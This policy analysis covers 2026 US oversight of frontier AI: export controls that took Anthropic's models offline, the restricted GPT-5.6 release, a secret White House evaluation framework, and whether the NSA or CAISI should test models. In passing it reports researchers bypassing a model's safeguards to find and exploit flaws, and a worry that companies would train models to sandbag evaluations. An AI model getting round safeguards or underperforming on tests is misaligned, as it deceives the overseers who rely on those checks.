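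On June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign national could use either model, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement applied both inside and outside the United States, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick gave no reason, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

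The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same ones. Anthropic argued that if the government applied that standard to everyone, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

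Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government has not published its evidence. But Anthropic was right to make the comparison with other models, because a bypass matters most when it gives an attacker something that other available tools do not.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers that Lutnick's letter cited. The first, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets officials tell a company that it needs a license because an item might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

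Mayer Brown, a law firm, found several weaknesses in applying these powers to Anthropic:

- The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its weights or source code.
- In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had taken the view that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code behind it, is not an export. Customers use Fable 5 remotely.
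- A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have it.
- The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner in the world.

An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considered whether the department could instead have treated the model's individual answers as exports. It concluded that the letter didn't fit that theory either, because Lutnick had restricted the models rather than particular answers. Mayer Brown did accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

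Others challenged the directive too. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it, and the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) questioned this new use of export controls in a letter to Lutnick. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the directive beforehand and that the law did not require them to.

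### The terms of their return

On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after nearly 19 days offline.

Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that this came after Anthropic agreed to steps against misuse. The most concrete was a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary programming.

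According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the safeguards in place before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reported this accurately, the government's civilian testers thought well of the safeguards that had supposedly justified the ban.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- earlier access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, together with their safeguards and help from Anthropic's staff;
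- quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and early sight of its reports on attackers;
- dedicated teams and computing power for joint research;
- work toward a shared, voluntary standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic presented these commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals and did not call them conditions of the models' return, so it is unclear how much the government demanded. Anthropic did not specify a number of days for the early access in the first commitment, which the pledges of 2023 and 2024 had also left open.

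### The request to limit GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch.

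Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about the plan on Wednesday, June 24. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, according to The Information. He added that OpenAI had told the government the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". He hoped for a general release of GPT-5.6 a couple of weeks later. Quartz (2026) put the number of partners in the preview at 20.

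Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the press reports cite any law as the basis for the request. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, not because the administration was becoming more heavy-handed.

Lutnick's role is harder to reconcile with that description. He spoke to Altman on the same Wednesday and, according to Axios' source, wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware reported that he warned Altman not to release GPT-5.6 publicly without approval. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had told senior officials about its plan for a limited release before the call.

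OpenAI made its objection public on June 26 in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The company wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks. OpenAI had agreed to it because it seemed the surest way to a wider release within weeks, and the company wanted to develop a "repeatable process" with the administration.

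In OpenAI's own tests, Sol did not reach the "critical" level of cyber capability, since it found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. Still, OpenAI acknowledged that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model, and gave that uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. It did not suggest that it would have let officials approve customers one by one if they hadn't asked.

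OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. It said the government's leadership had given it a green light, according to Fortune (2026). Altman said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks but did not describe them, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay made the model safer. He supported the government looking for problems in new models, as long as people could understand the process.

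### The framework finished in August

The order required officials to design the voluntary framework by August 1. On August 3 the White House announced that it had met the deadline but would not describe the framework's contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Semafor reported the next morning that the leading companies had yet to see the details. The companies may have commented on an early version without seeing the final one.

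Officials briefed companies on August 4. Attendees included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and some smaller companies, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, also listed Google and wrote that the companies present agreed to the arrangement.

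The public knows about the framework from people who attended or heard about these meetings. They told Axios that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". The order covers only cyber ability, so including "national security risks" could make the review broader than the order, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

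Officials from several parts of the government would review the models in secure environments, with a detailed log of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. This avoids the problem the institutes had with the faulty early version of o1 in 2024, but it leaves less time to fix anything the testers find.

Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, but it could also mean government employees. If Nolan is right, the framework would restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which few earlier proposals included.

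### Why the rules stayed secret

The order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the administration did not intend to publicize everything that was unclassified. Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document would keep changing, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

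These reasons justify keeping some of the framework secret, but not all of it. A published benchmark could help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold, and an attacker might learn from it which abilities worry the government. An enemy would probably learn much less from the length of a review or the name of the office that a developer should call. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told the Daily Signal there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". The expectation that the rules will change is also a weak reason for secrecy, since agencies publish and amend rules all the time.

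Both supporters and opponents of regulation criticized the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favors enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" (*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published.

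CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework by September 10, and there is no sign that it has done so since. Officials had told companies in August to expect a public event about it that month. It is not known whether or how they have changed the framework. The policy around it changed in the autumn, when the White House asked developers to let American officials test new models before UK AISI did and then dropped the request.

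### Open-weight models and smaller developers

The framework excludes open-weight models and explicitly does not restrict them after release. This exclusion is odd on safety grounds, because Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, while developers of open models cannot recall theirs. A review before release would therefore matter more for open models.

The exclusion makes more sense as an acknowledgment that a voluntary system has limits. Such a system depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and "China doesn't care about that". The Daily Signal reported on August 5 that the administration was considering adding open models. Since Chinese developers would have little reason to volunteer, the change would mostly affect American ones.

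Smaller developers complained that they had too little information about the review and too little access to it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would see the details, and Semafor found concern in the industry that other companies would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Stan wrote that open-source developers had been largely left out of the preview. According to Nolan, some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

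The other complaint was about sales. Smaller and open-source developers told Nolan they feared customers would come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". A bank choosing a model for its security team, for example, might well treat federal review as a mark of quality, even though the government has not promised to certify anything.

However, a developer outside the review also avoids its delays. Nolan noted that companies trying to catch up with the leaders might gain from facing fewer obstacles. Whether exclusion helps or hurts a small developer probably depends on its customers. One that sells to app makers may be glad to launch a month sooner, but one that sells to hospitals or federal agencies has more to lose from being left out. Publishing the rules would put little burden on the large developers and would at least let the small ones work out whether exclusion helps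 or hurts them.

### How voluntary the review was

The review under EO 14409 is legally voluntary. The order contains no penalty for refusing, so on paper a developer could decline the review and release its model the next day. The White House has also consistently called the framework voluntary. The directive against Anthropic was compulsory, but it rested on export-control law, not on the order.

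OpenAI's experience, the best test of this, suggests that a developer could not really do that. Lutnick called Altman 12 days after sending Anthropic a letter that took two models off the market. There is no evidence that he threatened OpenAI with the same, but he didn't need to, because Altman knew that the Commerce Department was willing to act within days of a launch and without giving a written reason.

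The weakness of the department's legal theory would have given OpenAI little protection in June. A developer that sued might well have won, but it could have spent weeks or months without its best product while competitors kept selling theirs.

A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of a similar letter can't explain all of its cooperation. Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview in April without any directive. Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July, Forlini reported, with no sign of a dispute. These companies had reasons of their own to let officials find serious flaws before criminals did.

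Most likely, then, developers could choose whether to give the government early access, and several gave it willingly. But they could not realistically have released a model like GPT-5.6 over the government's objection in the summer of 2026. This gave the government something close to the blocking power in the third set of rules for Heron, but with no published standard, time limit or right of appeal.

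### Effects on developers' interest in a legal process

Anthropic and OpenAI both supported legislation before these events. OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law on June 2, before the government restricted anything. Anthropic wrote on June 12 that the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments" under a statutory process, and added that it had already taken this position in public.

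But the events gave both companies a commercial reason to want a defined process. Developers had asked the British government in 2024 what would happen if testers found a fault, and the answer had now proved expensive for Anthropic. It had given its model to government testers before launch, apparently with a good result, and lost the model three days later because of a report from another company. Under a statute, a favorable test could at least have made it harder for the government to change its mind without new and serious evidence.

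The companies also became more specific about what they lacked. Anthropic wrote that governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on, and it began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed standard scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover.

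By Anthropic's account, the technique in the Amazon report would score low on the first two. It might score higher on discovery, since it essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic had not yet explained how to combine the four scores, and the method chosen would decide cases like this one. Anthropic had also just lost a dispute, so it had an obvious interest in writing the standard for the next one, though the involvement of Amazon, whose researchers found the bypass, is some check on this.

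OpenAI's request for a "repeatable process" was more modest because the administration could create one without Congress. The August framework may have given OpenAI some of what it wanted, since the companies that attended the briefing know more about the procedure than they did in June. But the framework can't bind the Commerce Department as a statute could, and outsiders can't check whether officials are following it.

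Anthropic asked for rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers". It had reason to want equal treatment, because while Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI was still selling GPT-5.5, which Anthropic found could reproduce everything in the Amazon report.

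## Civilian or security agencies, public or secret results

Officials gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the leading role in the review under Executive Order 14409, rather than CAISI, which was already testing unreleased models for the Commerce Department. The decision followed a dispute that divided the administration in spring 2026. In May, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large center inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to evaluate new models, according to a Washington Post report that MEXC quoted. Commerce officials opposed the plan. The June order did not create the center, but it put the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of a classified test of models' hacking ability and required them only to consult Commerce.

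Whether an agency is civilian or tied to security services does not determine how much it publishes. CAISI is a civilian body but has kept most of its evaluations private, while UK AISI has close ties to British intelligence and still publishes a good deal of research.

### What the choice changes for a developer

Suppose Alder, the company in the earlier example, gives CAISI access to its model Heron. The evaluations CAISI leads are unclassified, so its testers can use Heron on Alder's servers, and Alder doesn't have to hand over a copy. If the testers get past the safeguards after four hours, they can show Alder's engineers exactly what they typed. The engineers can then repeat the attack, dispute its importance or fix the fault. Alder has no formal right of appeal, but CAISI can't order it to do anything.

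A classified NSA test of Heron would have to run on machines cleared for secrets, so Alder would probably have to put a copy of the model on them. The order in the Federal Register calls for "appropriate" confidentiality and intellectual-property protections without specifying them. Few of Alder's engineers would have security clearances, and officials have to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so Alder might learn that Heron was a covered model but not which task had put it over the threshold.

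Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA would decide "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). He wrote that a company could decline to join the program but could not refuse the label. He was right that the order provides no appeal. But the label carries no legal duty, and the NSA could hardly test an unreleased model unless its developer shared it.

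In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposed that developers receive a written explanation of each decision, with narrow redactions for national security, and be able to appeal to another authority. She pointed out that export-control rules had for decades included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. The public thresholds let companies work out in advance whether the rules applied to them.

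Another proposal would check the NSA's work without declassifying it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It suggested adding outside assessors from federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. The assessors might catch mistakes, but Alder still wouldn't see the evidence, and a second assessment would take up part of a 30-day review.

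Rivals and the public would learn least from testing by the NSA. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* noted that the order does not require an unclassified report to Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Secret results would suit a developer whose model did badly, but would leave one whose model did well without an official finding to show customers.

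### OpenAI's case for CAISI and Ball's warning about licensing

OpenAI published its blueprint on the day Trump signed the order, and SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) drew attention to their difference over who should evaluate risks. The White House had chosen the NSA, but OpenAI wanted civilian scientists at CAISI. OpenAI still wanted the security agencies to "support evaluations in these domains in coordination with CAISI".

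OpenAI's reasons were mostly about accountability. It argued that governments, researchers, businesses and the public all need reliable information about how companies test and release frontier models. Secret findings can inform only officials. OpenAI also wanted tests for loss of control and automated AI research, where a codebreaking agency has no obvious advantage. It had a commercial reason to prefer CAISI too, since it had worked with CAISI since 2024 and the agency is not known to have delayed any OpenAI product.

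Dean Ball, who favors preempting state AI laws, gave a different reason. In a comment that thezvi quoted in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, he argued that the way to keep testing from becoming "a licensing regime" was to have a civilian agency do it and keep it mostly unclassified. He warned that classification raised the risk of a de facto permit system.

Ball did not explain how this would happen, but a developer that can't see the standard can't tell whether a model meets it, so its only safe course is to wait for official approval. Officials could also raise the standard, or apply it more strictly to a company they disliked, without anyone outside noticing.

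The events of June 2026 only partly support him. OpenAI did wait for approval that no law required. But the NSA's classified benchmark was not yet finished, and much of the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic came from the Commerce Department. CAISI is part of that department, so putting testing in a civilian agency is not, by itself, much protection against unofficial licensing. A published standard would probably do more, whichever agency applied it.

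Even that would have limits. thezvi argued that the security agencies and the White House would act on a sufficiently alarming test result whether or not they had specific authority. This would be true whether the finding came from CAISI or the NSA.

### The case for the security agencies

The best argument for NSA testing is that some tests need people and systems that CAISI does not have. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called the NSA the place "where our real computational brains are". In Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), he called it "insane" to deny the agency early access to the most capable hacking tools. Several people told the publication that the NSA had already been testing Anthropic's Mythos.

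Senator Mark Warner described an apparent result of such testing at a hearing on June 11. Citing the head of the NSA, he said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", KIRO 7 reported. Warner's account is secondhand, and the NSA declined to comment. If the account is roughly accurate, no civilian tester working on unclassified systems could have produced the finding.

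It also shows why officials want secrecy, since a report on how the model got in would show attackers how to break into the same systems until someone repaired them. Yet Warner disclosed the general result publicly without giving any detail an attacker could use. Officials can often keep a method secret without hiding that a test took place or that a model did alarmingly well.

The claim that security agencies have the expertise is truer of the NSA than of its partners in the review. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and judges that the Treasury lacked the expertise to lead. CAISI is small but has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the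 AI agency we need*.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the NSA could exploit the flaw or help get it fixed. heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* warned that the NSA and others would control whether and when such flaws got fixed. The order gives the NSA less control than that, since the Treasury leads the clearinghouse for repairing flaws and only consults the NSA. But if testing is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA has kept a flaw for its own use.

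Few people in the dispute wanted to exclude either side. Himes thought Commerce should have a role too. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised the NSA's "world-class" expertise in his June letter and asked the White House to let the two bodies work together.

### What Anthropic, Google and Microsoft said

None of the other three large developers has taken as clear a position as OpenAI. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic gave a range of duties to an unnamed government "Agency". In March 2025 it had asked for the institute to stay in Commerce, but also for classified computing, so it evidently saw a place for both civilian and classified testing.

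Google's plan for an industry-funded regulator also leaves the question open. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, discussed it in July with the legal publication Lawfare, which described the regulator as "overseen by a federal agency" (Frazier and Walker (2026), in *Scaling Laws*). That description fits the Commerce Department and other agencies equally well.

Microsoft came closest to OpenAI's view. It wrote in May that the necessary expertise was "uniquely held by institutions like CAISI" and UK AISI "and the government agencies they work with". This wording gives the civilian institutes the central role and the security agencies a secondary one. But Microsoft was announcing agreements with those two institutes and had reason to compliment them, so the statement is weak evidence that Microsoft would object to the NSA taking the lead.

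### The June order to stop publishing

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the Journal's account. Cairncross's office had proposed the intelligence-led testing center a month earlier.

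The pause would reportedly last while the government put the executive order into effect. Officials were also increasingly worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that "numerous agencies" were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but her statement did not explain the pause.

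By then CAISI and its predecessor had published joint reports with UK AISI on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and several evaluations of Chinese models. Budd defended the DeepSeek evaluations in particular, because they helped businesses avoid unsafe models. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which left room to keep some results secret.

Despite the pause, CAISI published two reports on Chinese models in July and another in September, so officials either relaxed the instruction within weeks or never applied it to Chinese models. The second explanation fits better, because no comparable report on an American model appears to have come out since. But even before June, CAISI's detailed public evaluations had mostly been of Chinese models, so the instruction may have affected what the public learned about American models less than the headlines implied.

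Developers can still disclose what government testers find. Transformer noted in July that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found fewer, or the companies may have left its findings out. The public can't tell which, and this makes it hard for CAISI to show Congress that it deserves more money.

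### CAISI's independence in November 2026

CAISI had also lost influence inside the government. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model in the days before the export-control directive, and its director, Chris Fall, briefed officials or received briefings on the model's abilities. But Transformer concluded that the tests had little effect on the decision. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

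For a few weeks that summer, CAISI's position seemed to be improving. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* cited a Financial Times report that CAISI and the NSA would both play a "crucial role" in new testing standards. But the White House kept the resulting framework secret, so outsiders cannot check what role CAISI received.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), a November Associated Press story about CAISI's informal reporting to the White House, did not name the office involved and relied on two former officials who spoke anonymously. It also reported that the White House had removed one CAISI director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, within days of his appointment in April. His replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in.

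The story's statement that CAISI had stopped publishing is too broad, because CAISI had published reports on Chinese models. Congress's questions also began before August, since Budd had written in June. These small faults do not affect the main claim about the White House. The White House did not answer the reporter's specific questions about the institute.

An informal reporting line is harder to monitor than a formal one. If a law made CAISI answer to the White House, Congress would know whom to question about a softened finding. Nobody has produced evidence that officials changed a result, but outsiders would be unlikely to find out if results stay private. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts".

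The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. Transformer reported that some members of the House science committee had discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, partly because Commerce's job of promoting business could conflict with safety. The Energy Department already has national-security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. By early December, there was no sign that the White House had reversed the informal arrangement or resumed publishing tests of American models.

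### What companies wanted published

OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted the public to learn more than the executive order guarantees, but they differed on who should tell it.

| Company | What would be published | Who would publish it | What could be withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | findings of CAISI's tests and the company's response; safety frameworks and transparency reports | the developer | security details, trade secrets, proprietary information |
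| Anthropic | summaries of tests; safety frameworks; a risk report at least every six months; an outside review of that report | the developer, and an independent evaluator for the review | trade secrets, and details that would endanger public safety, model security or national security, or that the law protects |
| Google | the developer's safety framework; auditors' reports would stay confidential | the developer | not specified |
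| Microsoft | what it learns from its work with the institutes | Microsoft | not specified |

OpenAI did not ask that CAISI publish its own findings. OpenAI also proposed periodic outside assessments that would report their findings to CAISI, but the blueprint does not require anyone to publish them. Suppose CAISI had tested Heron under OpenAI's plan. Alder might report that testers "identified a weakness in safeguards, which we have since strengthened" and redact the four hours as a security detail. Readers would have only Alder's judgment that the number was dangerous to reveal.

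Anthropic's plan has a better check on this. Alder would have to note what kind of information it had removed. An independent evaluator would see the full report and say publicly whether it thought the redactions were justified and whether it agreed with Alder about the risk. The evaluator could not reveal confidential details, but it could warn readers that Alder had left out something important. Anthropic also set the demanding test that a reader of the public version should reach roughly the same conclusion about risk as someone who had seen everything.

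Anthropic proposed exempting one type of report from public-records laws, the reports of serious safety incidents that developers would send to the government within 15 days. The exemption might encourage prompt and candid reporting, but it would also spare a company embarrassment after the danger had passed.

### Whom the secrecy protects

Keeping an unrepaired flaw secret serves security, and it also helps the developer keep its customers while it works on a repair. Once the flaw is fixed, an attacker gains little from a description of it, but customers may still want to know how badly the safeguards had failed. Permanent secrecy would therefore be harder to justify. If officials released findings after repairs, that would suggest they had withheld them mainly for security.

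The treatment of Chinese models is some evidence that security is not the only reason for keeping results secret. In September CAISI publicized the hacking ability of GLM-5.3, a model that criminals can download. If publicizing hacking ability were the main danger, that report would have been riskier than one about a closed American model. There is also an innocent explanation for the difference. American developers share unreleased models voluntarily and might share less if the government published unflattering results, so confidentiality would protect the government's access as well as the companies.

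De Mooy proposed that the government publish annual figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. An attacker would learn almost nothing from these figures, so a refusal to release them would suggest motives other than security, such as protecting companies from embarrassment or officials from scrutiny.

No evidence has emerged that developers asked for the June pause. OpenAI had called for published findings a week before the pause became public, and Anthropic argued that companies "should be required to publish" risk evaluations and summaries of test results. An inspector general with the right clearances could learn more by comparing the withheld reports with the dates of repairs and any company requests to keep the reports private.

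## Required testing without a power to block: OpenAI's 2026 proposal

In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI asked Congress to require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before their public release, but it did not want CAISI to "approve or block deployments". The proposal resembles the second set of rules for Alder's model Heron, but adds a duty to publish the findings and a deadline for the testers.

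### How the evaluation duty would work

Congress would first give CAISI money, staff and secure computers. Evaluation would become compulsory only once CAISI had "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". The blueprint does not specify who would decide that CAISI had reached that point. If Congress set a starting date, the requirement might take effect before CAISI was ready. If Congress left the decision to the commerce secretary, a secretary who disliked the requirement could delay it indefinitely.

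The duty would cover only the most capable models, though OpenAI did not propose a threshold. CAISI would measure what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains in the product customers would receive. For Heron, the testers would report the attack code and the four-hour bypass, and might recommend a stronger filter. Alder would decide whether to install it, but would have to publish the findings and its response. OpenAI did not specify whether a developer would have to publish before the launch.

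CAISI would have to finish testing within a period set by Congress. If it ran out of time because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. "Other constraints" could cover delays the developer had caused. In 2024 OpenAI gave the institutes a version of o1 with faults that they had to work around. A well-drafted statute would start the testing period only when testers had a working model and the access they needed.

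Developers also update their models often, so OpenAI wanted "clear thresholds" for when a later version needs another evaluation, but it did not suggest any. A threshold based only on ability would miss some risky updates, because a developer can make a product more dangerous by loosening its safeguards without changing the model. The developer would probably also be the one measuring each new version against the threshold, so it would be deciding whether its own product needed a government test.

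### Assessments between releases

To cover models that companies use internally, OpenAI proposed periodic technical assessments that would not depend on a launch. Private organizations certified by CAISI would assess every developer whose models passed certain levels of ability. The assessments would examine progress toward recursive self-improvement, the security of model weights, and how well the company monitors its own systems.

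These assessments are separate from the annual audit that OpenAI also wanted. An auditor would check whether Alder had followed its own safety framework, such as whether it had run the tests it promised. An assessor would examine the technology, including Alder's unreleased models.

Few organizations can do this work today, so CAISI would write the standards and give grants to new assessors. Fatima Faisal Khan, who analyzed the blueprint in a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, doubted that the government needs private assessors at all. The government uses them to check the security of cloud services because there are too many for officials to check themselves. But there are only about five frontier developers, and Khan thought government assessors might start sooner and would not depend on fees from the companies they assess. She accepted that a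 mix of government and private assessors might make sense if the number of models grew.

OpenAI wanted "multiple sources of expertise rather than a single institutional gatekeeper", and private firms can pay salaries that CAISI can't. But these firms would recruit from the same small group of experts, so the number of assessors would not grow in proportion to the number of certified firms.

A more basic difficulty is that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. OpenAI wanted CAISI to work one out with the developers and to use measurements they supply. Khan warned that whoever defines this benchmark "defines what counts as dangerous". She recommended that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over their content.

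### Five models and room for two

The effect of the deadline depends on how many models arrive at once. In this invented case, the statute gives CAISI 30 days, each evaluation takes all 30, and CAISI can run two at a time. Alder submits Heron in the same week that four other developers submit models. CAISI spends the 30 days evaluating two of the five, and the developers of the other three may then release their models without CAISI having tested them.

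If CAISI doubles its capacity, it can finish four evaluations, and only one model may be released untested. In general, if CAISI can run *c* evaluations at once and each takes *t* days, it can finish *c* × ⌊*D*/*t*⌋ within a limit of *D* days. The brackets mean rounding down, because only finished evaluations count.

| Evaluations at a time | Days per evaluation | Evaluations possible in 30 days | Models that may be released untested |
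|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 15 | 8 | 0 |

Halving the length of each test doubles the number that testers can complete, just as doubling their capacity would. But testers who hurry are more likely to miss what a model can do, so a tight deadline could lead to more evaluations while testers learn less from each one.

Developers launch models in clusters. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Astra, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna within about three weeks. CAISI could hire enough testers for the busiest month and have them evaluate Chinese models or improve their methods the rest of the year, but Congress has never given it enough money to do this. Khan calculated that a House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, roughly ten times its reported budget. She expected the shortage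 to be in expert staff and classified computing systems, since running a finished model costs much less than training one.

The blueprint also sets no order for testing models. CAISI could start with those that looked most dangerous in the developers' own tests. If it instead tested models in order of arrival and Heron came fourth, Heron would reach the market before any government tester had found the attack code.

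Alder would still have one reason to want the evaluation finished. The blueprint would bar federal agencies from using unevaluated systems, so Alder might lose its government customers if the deadline were missed. Losing them would matter little to a developer that sells mostly to the public.

### Why OpenAI did not want CAISI to have a veto

If CAISI had a veto, the three developers left in the queue would have to wait to release their models. At two evaluations a month, CAISI would finish two of those models on day 60 and the last on day 90, so the shortage of testers would cost the developers up to two months of sales. Under OpenAI's plan, the shortage would instead expose the public to untested models.

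OpenAI had a financial interest in avoiding the delay. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) noted that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and that federal requirements could hurt the industry's profits if they slowed new models. Hospitals and security teams also lose when a useful and safe model arrives late. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued against any regulatory agency partly because it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", as Fortune (2026) reported. He also thought the queues would help China, because it would not impose the same limits on itself.

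OpenAI also wanted developers to "remain responsible for deployment decisions". If CAISI had approved Heron and someone then used it to attack a water plant, Alder's lawyers would cite the approval in court. If CAISI had only given advice, Alder could not say that the government had made the decision. This argument is sound as long as the law makes developers pay for the harm they cause. The blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors" from liability, but it leaves the legal standard to Congress.

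There is also a political argument that officials could use a power to block models against a company the president dislikes, or to help one he likes. Khan criticized much of the blueprint but considered it legitimate to want to avoid "a single government censor" between a company and its customers. In June 2026, officials took two models off the market without giving a reason, which lends weight to this argument. But they did so without any veto over releases, so denying CAISI one would not prevent this from happening again.

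thezvi supported time-limited evaluation without an automatic block, and thought it would actively help developers. One commenter on that post worried that companies would train models to do badly on tests that could cancel a release. An advisory test gives them less reason to do so, though a developer that must publish the result still has some.

### The objection about capacity

Khan called the evaluation duty the heart of the framework and "the place where 'mandatory' quietly becomes closer to 'advisory.'" Her main objection was that the duty binds only when CAISI has the capacity to test. When CAISI is overloaded, companies release important models without an evaluation, and this is most likely when several companies have made advances at once.

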